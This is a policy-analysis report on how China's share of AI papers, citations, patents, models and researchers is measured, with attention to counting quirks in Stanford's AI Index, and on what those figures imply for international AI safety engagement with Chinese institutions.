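# China's share of AI research and industry, and whether it should guide international AI safety engagement

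## What is counted, and what engagement means

China and the United States build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence, and China now leads on some measures. Chinese institutions produced 17.8% of AI papers in 2024 and American institutions 7.3%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*. The United States is still well ahead in industry, with 59 notable models to China's 35 in 2025 and $285.9 billion of private investment to China's $12.4 billion.

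Figures like these have led people working on AI safety, who are few and have little money, to ask whether they should spend more of their effort in China. In practice that would mean more joint work with Chinese researchers, more talks with Chinese companies and officials, and perhaps help in building the Chinese institutions that test AI systems. Outsiders have a reason to care, because a badly safeguarded model can cause harm outside the country that made it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote before the Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing in May 2026 that a model from either San Francisco or Shenzhen "can be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere".

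China's share of AI research and industry isn't enough on its own to decide where to send people and money, and much depends on what the percentages measure.

### The AI Index and what it counts

Many of the figures in this debate come from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Stanford has published it since 2017 (Stanford HAI, *Inside the AI Index*, 2026). A steering committee of people from academia and industry runs it, and the 2026 committee includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google. Stanford describes the Index as independent, and policymakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union cite it.

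The Index is largely a compilation. Its staff take papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, patents from a European Patent Office database, and models from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Gaps and quirks in those sources therefore pass into the Index, and from there into speeches and newspaper articles.

Three different things are counted as a country's weight in AI. One is research output, which means papers, citations to them, and patents. The Index credits a paper to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, and a country's publication share is the percentage of the world's AI papers credited to it. This share can show how much work a country's institutions publish, and citations can show how much other researchers draw on that work. The share can't show how good the typical paper is, as Stanford HAI acknowledges,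 and the analysis covers only publications in English. It also counts a paper on recognising objects in photographs the same as one on training large language models.

Talent data cover where AI researchers studied, where they work now and how many move. They can show where someone might recruit or train safety researchers. Paper counts are a poor substitute because they are assigned by the employer's location. A researcher who grew up and studied in Beijing and now works at Stanford adds to the American total.

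Industry covers companies, chips, investment and the models that companies release. It shows more directly than paper counts who could build or release a dangerous system, and so whose decisions a safety effort would have to change. Universities write most AI papers, while companies make more than nine in ten of the notable models. A country could therefore dominate the paper count without its professors having any say over what its companies release.

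### Frontier models and open weights

Epoch AI calls a model "notable" if it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or attracted many citations. The list is compiled by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that it is not a census of AI development.

Frontier models are a narrower category, made up of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. The boundary therefore moves as the technology improves and as the conditions of use change, including the tools and permissions that people give a system. Epoch can list a model as notable because researchers cite it heavily, even if it is far from the most capable, so the 59-to-35 count of notable models is only a rough indication of who leads at the frontier.

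The other distinction that matters for China is whether a company publishes its model's weights, or parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. These open-weight models are often called "open source", but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most such releases leave out the training data and the process that produced the model, and so are not fully open.

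The same framework describes open-weight release as one-directional. A company can open a closed model at any time, but it can't close an open one because other people already have copies. If a closed model turns out to help users design a pathogen, its developer can add a filter, block accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to copies people have already downloaded. Outsiders who hope to change such a model therefore have to do so before release. This matters particularly for China because its companies publish the weights of some of their strongest systems. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, ran an essay on whether it is safe for China to open-source its best models.

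### Safety, responsible AI and *anquan*

In this report, AI safety research means work on preventing severe harm from AI, including misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. Stanford's AI Index measures a wider category, responsible AI. Its staff search for keywords in the papers accepted at six leading AI conferences and sort the results into four subtopics: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. In 2025, fewer than half of these papers fell under security and safety.

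Even that subtopic is broad, because its paper count merges security and safety, which Stanford HAI defines separately elsewhere in the same report. Security means protection against cyber threats and misuse, and safety means working out how a system might behave outside its normal bounds, whom that could hurt, and how to manage the risk. Neither definition mentions loss of human control. A country could do very well on the responsible AI count with little research on the risks that most worry people in AI safety.

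The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". According to the Shanghai news outlet Sixth Tone, the two meanings in AI are human control over AI and matters such as cybersecurity and "content security", which is control over what a system outputs. English is unusual in separating safety from security, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which reserves "security" for cases where somebody is attacking. Translators into English have to choose one word or use both. When major Chinese AI companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024, the Chinese title had only *anquan*, while the English text referred to "AI safety and security".

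The word's breadth matters in practice because the Chinese state also uses it for political control. Companies must file a model with the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before they can legally launch it in the country. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a standard that the CAC released in March 2025. The standard lists 31 risks that developers must guard against and requires them to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. Some of the risks would be familiar to a Western safety team, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

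*Anquan* can refer to more than censorship. A 2025 Chinese government framework includes loss of human control and the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the serious threats from AI. The only way to tell which kind of safety a Chinese document refers to is to look at the risks it lists.

### Forms of engagement

Safety engagement is contact meant to reduce the risks from AI. Ordinary scientific collaboration, such as a joint Chinese–American paper on medical imaging, does not count. Forms of safety engagement differ mainly in whom they try to reach.

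Joint research and fellowships are aimed at academics, in the hope that more people in China will be able to do safety research and want to make a career of it. Career prospects are an obstacle. A researcher surnamed Fu told Sixth Tone that such work had mostly depended on people's own motivation, and that they needed to know it would not hold them back. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists university groups in Beijing and Shanghai that already publish in the field. It also names Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that develops its own models and studies the safety of frontier systems. Translation is also part of this engagement. According to the guide, Western coverage of AI is quickly translated for Chinese readers, but much less is translated for English readers.

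Engagement with companies mostly takes the form of safety commitments and shared testing. A commitment is a public promise about what a developer will do before and after it releases a model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed the set of commitments behind the December 2024 pledge. Shared testing is more demanding, since it means running the same checks for dangerous abilities on models from different countries and comparing the results. Open weights make part of this easier because a tester can download the model without anyone's permission. A person can also take a safety job at a Chinese company. 80,000 Hours lists this as an option but warns that the recruit may end up just speeding up AI development.

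Work on standards and safety institutes is aimed at government agencies. A technical standard specifies what developers should test for and how, so it has more lasting influence than a promise. In March 2026 a new national standards group on AI safety, chaired by Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen, met for the first time. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou suggested that countries explore ways to recognise each other's test results. One of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A foreign body that wanted to pursue Zhou's idea would be dealing with both Zhou and this vice-chair.

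Safety institutes are government-backed organisations that work to reduce AI risks. The British and American ones test frontier models themselves. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name puts development first and is closer to "research network on AI development and safety". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the main study of the organisation, describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, including Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua University, whose chief function is to represent China abroad. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but some of its members do, with tests ranging from whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals to whether it produces text that officials consider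 harmful to China's image. Singer and colleagues found signs of government support for CnAISDA but could not establish the exact relationship, so a foreign safety institute that signs an agreement with it can't be sure how much of the Chinese state is involved.

Engagement also includes talks. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, and track 2 talks are unofficial ones between scientists, think-tank scholars or former officials. In track 1.5 talks, serving officials join an unofficial meeting. Only officials can commit a government, but they come with instructions and tend to speak carefully. Scientists can go into technical detail and report what they learn to officials at home. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight track 1.5 or track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024. The United States and China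 opened an official AI dialogue in May 2026.

Concordia AI, whose newsletters and surveys supply much of this detail, is a Beijing social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. It takes part in the contacts it reports on. *Kwan Yee Ng*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of a Concordia manager, lists United Nations work and track 2 dialogues among the projects she manages at Concordia. This gives Concordia unusually good access to Chinese researchers and officials, and some interest in showing that the contacts are worthwhile.

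These targets overlap more in China than the categories suggest. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some tie to the government. Zhou Bowen, who runs a laboratory that belongs to CnAISDA, also chairs a national standards group, so a research partnership with his laboratory is also a connection to someone who helps write the rules. Whether that makes the partnership more valuable or more risky depends a good deal on one's view of the Chinese state.

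People fall into four broad camps on engagement with China and what the figures imply. 80,000 Hours and others want more people to direct their safety work toward China. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, favours narrow talks combined with heavy pressure through export controls. Others argue against building safety institutions with China at all, and they can draw on the China Media Project's account of what *anquan* means to the Chinese Communist Party. The fourth camp holds that a country's share of papers or models is a poor guide to where safety work should go.

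## China's share of AI papers, citations and patents

China leads the world on most counts of AI research output, though the size of its lead depends a lot on the counting method. The most widely quoted figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* and cover 2024, when researchers published about 258,000 AI papers. China's share was 17.8%, Europe's 11.1%, India's 7.6% and the United States' 7.3%. All other countries together had 17.1%. The remaining 39.3% of papers have no known country, so the other percentages may understate the true shares.

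China also leads in citations, with 20.6% of the world total, against 19.5% for Europe and 12.6% for the United States. The United States still leads among the most influential papers, but its lead has shrunk each year. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021, 64 had an author at an American institution and 33 had one at a Chinese institution. For papers from 2024, the numbers were 46 and 41.

China's lead is largest in patents. It accounted for 74.2% of AI patents granted in 2024, and the United States for 12.1%. In 2015 the American share was 42.8% and China's was under 20%.

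### How Stanford counts papers

To count AI papers, Stanford HAI starts with English-language papers that the OpenAlex catalogue lists under computer science. A program called the CSO Classifier compares each title and abstract with about 15,000 research topics, looking first for exact matches and then for words with related meanings, and discards outliers. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, roughly 2,400 of the topics belong to AI, and Stanford HAI counts any paper that matches one of them.

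Leaving out papers in Chinese lowers China's total by an unknown amount. Counting only computer science papers also excludes some AI work, such as studies by social scientists who use AI methods.

About 41% of computer science papers now count as AI. In 2024, about 118,000 papers dealt with computer vision and 34,000 with generative AI, the technology behind chatbots (a paper can have several topics). Most papers counted as AI, from any country, therefore have little to do with the general-purpose systems that most worry people in AI safety.

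### Shared papers

Stanford HAI gives one credit to every country with an author on a paper, a method called full counting. Its example is a paper with two authors at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution. Under full counting, the United States and China get one credit each. Fractional counting splits a single credit among the authors, so the United States gets two thirds and China one third.

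Suppose the world's whole output were two papers, one with two American authors and one Chinese author, and the other written entirely by Americans. American authors would appear on 100% of papers and Chinese authors on 50%. Full counting would give out three credits, 67% of them to the United States and 33% to China. Fractional counting would give 83% and 17%. Full counting gives a larger share than fractional counting to the country that supplies the minority of authors.

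Stanford HAI's percentages are probably shares of credits, because they add up to exactly 100% with the unknown papers included. Percentages of papers would add up to more, since a joint paper would appear under two countries. If they are shares of credits, the proportion of AI papers with at least one Chinese author is a little higher than 17.8%.

China is the strongest AI collaborator for researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to an analysis by Digital Science, the company behind the Dimensions research database. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises the analysis.

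Other analysts who use OpenAlex also put China first, by varying margins. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses the OECD's fractional counts and puts China at 35.9% of AI papers in 2025, about three times the United States' 12.0%, though the 2025 data are provisional. By this count, China first overtook the United States around 2006, before the current AI boom. *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* (Poleg) counts every paper with at least one author in the country and finds that China had about twice as many as the United States in 2025. This method should give a smaller ratio, because it counts each joint paper in full for both countries, which pulls their totals together. The two analysts also define an AI paper differently, so the counting rule can't account for the whole difference.

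### Papers with no known country

Hung puts China's share of AI papers in 2024 at 33.1% and Stanford HAI puts it at 17.8%, although both use OpenAlex. Most of the difference comes from papers with no known country. Hung's national shares add up to 100%, so they exclude these papers, while Stanford HAI counts them in the total.

A paper has no country listed when the catalogue has no usable record of where its authors work, for instance because the institution's name is missing or written in a form the software can't match. Excluding these papers leaves 60.75% of the total. China's share then rises from 17.76% to 29.2% (17.76 / 60.75), and the American share from 7.29% to 12.0% (7.29 / 60.75).

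The same sum for 2023 uses the figures in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), in which 20.65% of papers had no known country:

| | 2023, as published | 2023, known countries only | 2024, as published | 2024, known countries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 29.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 19.2% | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
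| United States | 9.2% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Other countries | 22.5% | 28.4% | 17.1% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | – | 39.3% | – |

China's published share of AI papers fell by a quarter between the two editions, but its share of the papers with a known country stayed the same. Every published share fell because the share of papers with an unknown country nearly doubled, which Stanford HAI attributes to a likely change in the catalogue's coverage. The share of Chinese AI papers from government institutions also jumped, from 7% in the 2023 figures to 25% in the 2024 ones. No country's research system changes that much in a year, so the catalogue's labels probably changed.

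The 29.2% figure assumes that papers whose country is unknown come from the same mix of countries as the rest. If none of them were Chinese, China's share would be 17.8%, and if all of them were, it would be 57%. China's lead over the United States is much more certain than the exact percentage. The United States would match China only if its share of the unknown papers were about 27 percentage points larger than China's, and it has only 12% of the known ones.

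Some evidence supports the assumption. Between the two editions, the share of papers with unknown origin grew by almost 20 percentage points while the geographic mix of the rest barely changed, which suggests that papers lost their labels at similar rates everywhere. But in Hung's data, China's share rose from 29.6% to 33.1% over the same year. If that rise was real, Chinese papers lost their labels more often than others, and 29.2% is too low. A reasonable working figure for China is about 30% of the world's AI papers, give or take several percentage points.

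### Old figures in new articles

Some press coverage has also misreported the published figures. On 19 April 2026, soon after the new Index came out, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave China 23.2% of AI publications and 69.7% of AI patents and presented both as new findings. The research chapter of the 2026 edition gives 17.8% and 74.2%. The article's figures exactly match those for 2023 in the previous year's edition, so they probably came from there. The article also described the patents as "filed", although Stanford HAI counts only granted patents. daily.dev, a news aggregator for software developers, carried the same two old figures.

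Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* and The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows* contain a different mistake. Both report China's figures correctly but give India's share of papers, 7.6%, as the United States' share. The error is too small to mislead readers much.

The Next Web paired China's share of papers in an earlier year (23.2%) with its share of citations in 2024 (20.6%), which could mislead readers into thinking that Chinese papers attract fewer citations than their number would suggest. The 2024 figures, 17.8% of papers and 20.6% of citations, suggest the opposite. Neither comparison is reliable, because papers of unknown country make up a large part of the paper total and a much smaller part of the citation total.

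### How much the patents are worth

Stanford HAI counts all filings for the same invention as one patent and assigns it to the country whose office published the first grant, which may not be the inventor's country. An American company that received its first grant from China's patent office would add to China's 74.2% share. The distortion may be small, since most inventors probably file at home first.

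Analysts usually judge a patent's influence by its forward citations, the references that later patents make to it. American patents received 51.9% of all forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. Stanford HAI compares the 51.9% with the American share of grants, 12.1%, but this exaggerates the contrast because the grant figure covers only one of those fifteen years. The American share of grants was much larger earlier in the period, and older patents have had longer to collect citations.

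The share of patents that go uncited gives a fairer comparison. Stanford HAI estimates the probability that a patent still has no citation ten years after publication, using a method that allows for patents too young to have a ten-year record. The estimate is 44% for China and 19% for the United States, so American patents do look more influential on this measure. The United States is the outlier, though, since the figures for South Korea (42%) and Europe (35%) are closer to China's.

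Part of the American advantage may come from citation practices. Applicants in the United States have a legal duty to disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know of, so their reference lists are long. Patents everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, a tendency called home bias, so these long lists mostly benefit American patents. American filings also cite Chinese patents far more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. This may be because American inventors draw more on Chinese work than Chinese inventors draw on American work, or because American filings cite more of everything.

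Another reason to discount the Chinese total is that inventors file a high proportion of Chinese AI patents only in China, according to *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of China's AI industry that relies partly on data from the late 2010s. The study suggests that these inventors are mainly interested in the domestic market. A patent protects an invention only where it is granted, so a company that expected to sell abroad would normally pay for protection there too. Filing only at home therefore suggests modest ambitions, though China's market is big enough for some of these patents to be valuable. The study attributes the low citation rate to Chinese patents being relatively new, but the ten-year estimate weakens that explanation.

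State policy has also rewarded volume. For years Chinese local governments subsidised patent filings, and many universities paid their staff cash bonuses for papers in indexed journals. In 2020 the government told universities to stop paying by the paper, and in 2021 the national patent office announced that subsidies would end by 2025. Such payments encourage people to split one result into several papers or to patent something with no commercial use. They can't explain all of the volume, because examiners vet patents before granting them and reviewers normally vet journal papers. But they are a good reason to treat 74.2% as a measure of activity rather than invention.

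### Citations and high-impact papers

The influence of Chinese papers is harder to measure than their number. The 2023 data allow a rough comparison because the 2025 edition gives the share of unknown origin for both papers and citations. Papers with no known country made up 20.7% of the total but drew only 7.5% of citations. Without them, China had 29.2% of papers and 24.4% of citations, and the United States had 11.6% and 14.1%. The average Chinese paper therefore drew about a sixth fewer citations than the average paper of known origin, and the average American paper about a fifth more.

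Hung reaches a much more favourable conclusion about China. In the OECD's data for 2025, China has about 48% of high-impact papers and about 38% of all papers, while the US and Europe each have roughly the same share of both. Hung takes this as evidence that China now leads in quality as well as volume. Hung also reports that the average Chinese paper has drawn more citations than the average American one since 2018 or 2019, but this is hard to accept. The data give Chinese papers from 2025 an average of around 38 citations, though they had had little more than a year to collect any. The American average falls steadily toward the present, as expected when newer papers have had less time to be cited, but the Chinese average rises. This looks more like a fault in the data than a change in quality.

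Digital Science's analysis also puts China well ahead. According to GovCon Exec's *China Leading in Global AI Research*, China draws more than 40% of the world's citation attention in AI. Stanford HAI's figure for citations is about half that. Digital Science and Stanford HAI use different databases, and the gap is wide enough that either figure should be quoted with its source.

Home bias could inflate all of these totals. If researchers prefer to cite colleagues in their own country, as patent applicants do, a country that writes nearly a third of all papers will collect many citations simply because it publishes so much. Counting only citations from abroad would avoid this problem, but Stanford HAI's shares and Hung's both include domestic citations.

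The United States still leads among the 100 most-cited AI papers, but its lead fell from 31 papers in 2021 to five in 2024. The 2024 list covers fewer than one in 2,500 of that year's papers, and it changes easily from one edition to the next as citations accumulate. Stanford HAI also assigns each organisation to the country of its headquarters, so a paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would presumably count as American.

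A Chinese source agrees that the United States leads in the most competitive AI venues, which are mostly conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. In July 2026 the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, released its own index of national AI strength. The institute's Li Xiuquan said that China still had fewer highly cited papers at top AI conferences than the United States, as Liu Yin (刘垠, 2026) reported in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The institute has little reason to understate China's position, so Li's statement deserves some weight against Hung's result. Both can be true if China leads in a broad high-impact category and the United States leads in a narrow one.

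International collaboration complicates any national ranking of this kind, because some of the best papers on China's list are also on the American one. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) defines a high-impact paper as one in the top 5% for citations over five years, among papers from the same year. It finds that the odds of high impact are 24% higher for papers with authors in more than one country, after allowing for subfield and company involvement. For a typical paper, that would mean a chance of about 6% instead of 5%. Collaboration need not be the cause, since stronger researchers may simply find foreign partners more easily. Topic also matters, because many kinds of robotics paper are less likely to reach the top 5%, and a country that specialises in them will rank lower however good its researchers are.

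### Research that companies don't publish

None of these counts includes work that companies keep private. Companies alone wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2021 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, while their share of notable models kept growing. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index attributes the fall to many company laboratories publishing less often or disclosing less in what they publish. The 2026 edition names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer reveal basic facts about their largest models, such as the amount of training data.

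All three are American, so the secrecy probably lowers the American totals more than the Chinese ones. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of American papers in the top 100 fell by 18, and the number written by companies alone fell by 11. If most of those 11 were American, secrecy could account for more than half of the American decline.

The movement of researchers has a similar effect. Hung cites work by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that deep learning specialists and highly cited academics are the most likely to leave universities for technology companies. At companies, they write fewer of the papers that OpenAlex records. The American share of papers can therefore fall while the American research effort grows, and the researchers who left are the ones whose papers attracted the most citations.

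## Where AI researchers train and work

Paper counts credit researchers to the country of their current employer, which doesn't show where they trained. Yang Zhilin, who runs the Chinese AI company Moonshot, completed his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot in 2023.

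Analysts have three ways of classifying a researcher like Yang. Under the first, author affiliation, he would have counted as American while he was at Carnegie Mellon and would count as Chinese now. Under the second, country of first degree, which is a rough stand-in for nationality, he counts as Chinese throughout. The third, career tracking, records each move, so it can show who leaves and who comes back. It also takes the most work, so studies often use small samples or rely on software that makes matching errors.

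Counting AI researchers by where they trained can give a very different result from counting them by where they work. In a sample of authors at a leading AI conference in 2019, 29% had a first degree from China but only 11% worked there. The 29% reflects how many researchers Chinese universities educated, and the 11% how many Chinese employers had kept or attracted.

### The AI Index leaves China out

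The 2026 AI Index reports that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, with 220,520 authors and inventors in 2025, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. China isn't in the ranking because the figures come from Zeki, a company that looks for people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, Zeki found 658,000 of them "outside of China", in 21 countries.

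The research chapter mentions this limit in its body but not in its highlights. Stanford HAI's summary article also omits it, and describes the United States as home to the most AI researchers and developers "by far". According to The Economist, Digital Science finds that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Digital Science counts a broader group than Zeki does, and 47% of the Chinese researchers in it are students. The United States might still lead in top talent, but Zeki's data aren't enough to show whether it does.

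The Index also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. But the chart behind this claim shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall sharply even if arrivals stay the same. For example, if 1,000 people arrive each year and departures rise from 700 one year to 970 the next, net flow falls 90%, from 300 to 30.

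Stanford HAI puts American net flow at 324.6 in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. These look like monthly averages, since the values in the chart are all whole numbers divided by twelve. If so, the United States gained about 310 people over the latest year, very few compared with the 220,520 already there. The two percentages imply net flows of about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024, so net flow was higher in 2022 than in 2017, and the whole decline came after 2022.

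The drop in the last year is the least certain part. Zeki relies on online career profiles, which people often update late, and assumes they haven't moved until their profiles change. This hides recent moves in both directions and pulls the estimated net flow toward zero. It is also unclear how Zeki counts moves between San Francisco and Beijing, since it doesn't cover China. The United States has probably become less attractive to AI researchers, but the 89% figure doesn't measure how many fewer are arriving.

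### Authors at NeurIPS

The best data that include China come from NeurIPS, a yearly machine learning conference that accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank of the Paulson Institute, randomly sampled 175 papers from the 2019 conference and used sources such as LinkedIn and personal websites to find where each of the 675 authors had studied and worked. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the study for the 2022 conference.

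Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, have since studied 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40% of the total. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) gives the main results, which appear here beside MacroPolo's for 2019:

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie China | 2025, Carnegie China |
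|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| First degree from China and working elsewhere | 18% | 20% | 18% |

The last row is the share of researchers with a Chinese first degree multiplied by the proportion of those researchers who work outside China. MacroPolo's own figures for 2022 were 28% working in China and 42% in the United States, so differences of a few percentage points between columns mean little.

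The Economist separately analysed 600 of the 2025 papers, with almost 4,000 authors. It estimated that half the authors had begun their careers in China, about 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. These figures are all lower than Carnegie China's, but in both studies China has overtaken the United States as a place of work.

China's lead among NeurIPS authors probably overstates its lead among good AI researchers. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's habit of releasing models openly may encourage its companies to publish. Many of the best American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. Some of the shift toward China is therefore a change in who submits papers, though that probably doesn't explain all of a 30-point rise in six years.

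### Who stays and who goes back

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs.

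An 87% stay rate is close to the historical norm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that through 2018 about nine in ten Chinese nationals with American doctorates in AI stayed for at least five years. The 87% figure is based on only 100 people, so the true rate could easily be seven points higher or lower. Sheehan and Zhuang classify employers by headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's Beijing office would count as having stayed.

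The Economist's figures show more movement back to China. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Both results can be right, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already established in the United States in 2019, while The Economist took a new sample that includes recent graduates. This sample may also overstate returns, because someone who goes home to a Chinese university has more reason to publish at NeurIPS than a former classmate at OpenAI.

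More senior people do seem to be returning. 이's article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*, cites an April 2026 Financial Times report in which three headhunters said they had helped about 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in twelve months, up from single digits the year before. Three headhunters see only part of the market, but the people who move can be important. Wu Yonghui left Google after 17 years to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent.

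The larger change is that fewer Chinese students leave China. A careers adviser at Tsinghua told the Financial Times that about 20% of its engineering graduates now apply to American doctoral programs, down from about half before the pandemic.

### The team behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American competitors in January 2025, is the best-studied case of a home-trained team. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution study, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, the catalogue that Stanford HAI uses to count papers. They found institutional affiliations for 201 of them. Of those, 111 (55%) had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, while 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

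The Hoover Institution (2026) extended the analysis to seven papers and 356 authors. It found that 145 of the 271 with known institutions (53.5%) had only Chinese affiliations. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

OpenAlex has trouble distinguishing people who share a name, a common problem with Chinese names in the Latin alphabet. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a fuel cell maker, all unlikely affiliations for people who build chatbots. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China, while Zegart and Johnston record one of them, Daya Guo, at institutions in both the United States and Britain. Research visits could explain some of this. But mistaking a researcher for a foreign namesake can only add a foreign affiliation,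 so the errors probably make the team look more international than it is, and the share trained in China may be well over half.

### Visas, exit rules and suspicion

Sheehan and Zhuang date American restrictions on Chinese students to 2018. The US government limited some student visas and discussed banning all Chinese students, and long delays in visa renewals left many students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. For years the United States has also restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to military–civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies.

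Universities have come under pressure too. According to The Economist, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019. He argues that turning Chinese students away weakens American research more than China's. The NeurIPS data give this some support, since the Chinese graduates who once went to American institutions now mostly work in China.

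China has its own restrictions. InfoCom reports that Beijing can now bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they break export controls in a way that threatens national industrial or technological security. An AI engineer who plans to discuss technical work at a foreign workshop has to consider whether doing so would break those controls. China has also introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offers them large research grants, with modest results so far. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way.

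Ethnic Chinese scientists in the United States have also faced suspicion of spying. Prosecutors brought a series of prominent cases against Chinese researchers, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. In another survey, of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Several engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had searched their devices or their friends' devices.

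Far fewer have left, at least in AI, though returns to China across all sciences have grown a great deal. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) counts 31 scientists who returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the overall total came from the United States. It is hard to say how much of this growth is due to fear. Ma also credits China's stronger AI industry, where pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels.

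### Contact without crossing a border

Safety organisations can reach many Chinese-trained researchers through a seminar or fellowship in San Francisco, without going to China or making an agreement with a Chinese institution. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to the Paulson Institute study cited by KrASIA. The Economist puts the figure at about 35% for 2025, while Ma says it has risen by four points, so it is at least a third on either account. The Economist also looked at 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including design and marketing staff, and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution.

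Authors with a Chinese first degree who work outside China made up 18% of NeurIPS authors in both 2019 and 2025. The conference accepted almost four times as many papers in 2025, so there were several times as many of these authors. But their share of all NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree fell from 63% in 2019 to 31% in 2025.

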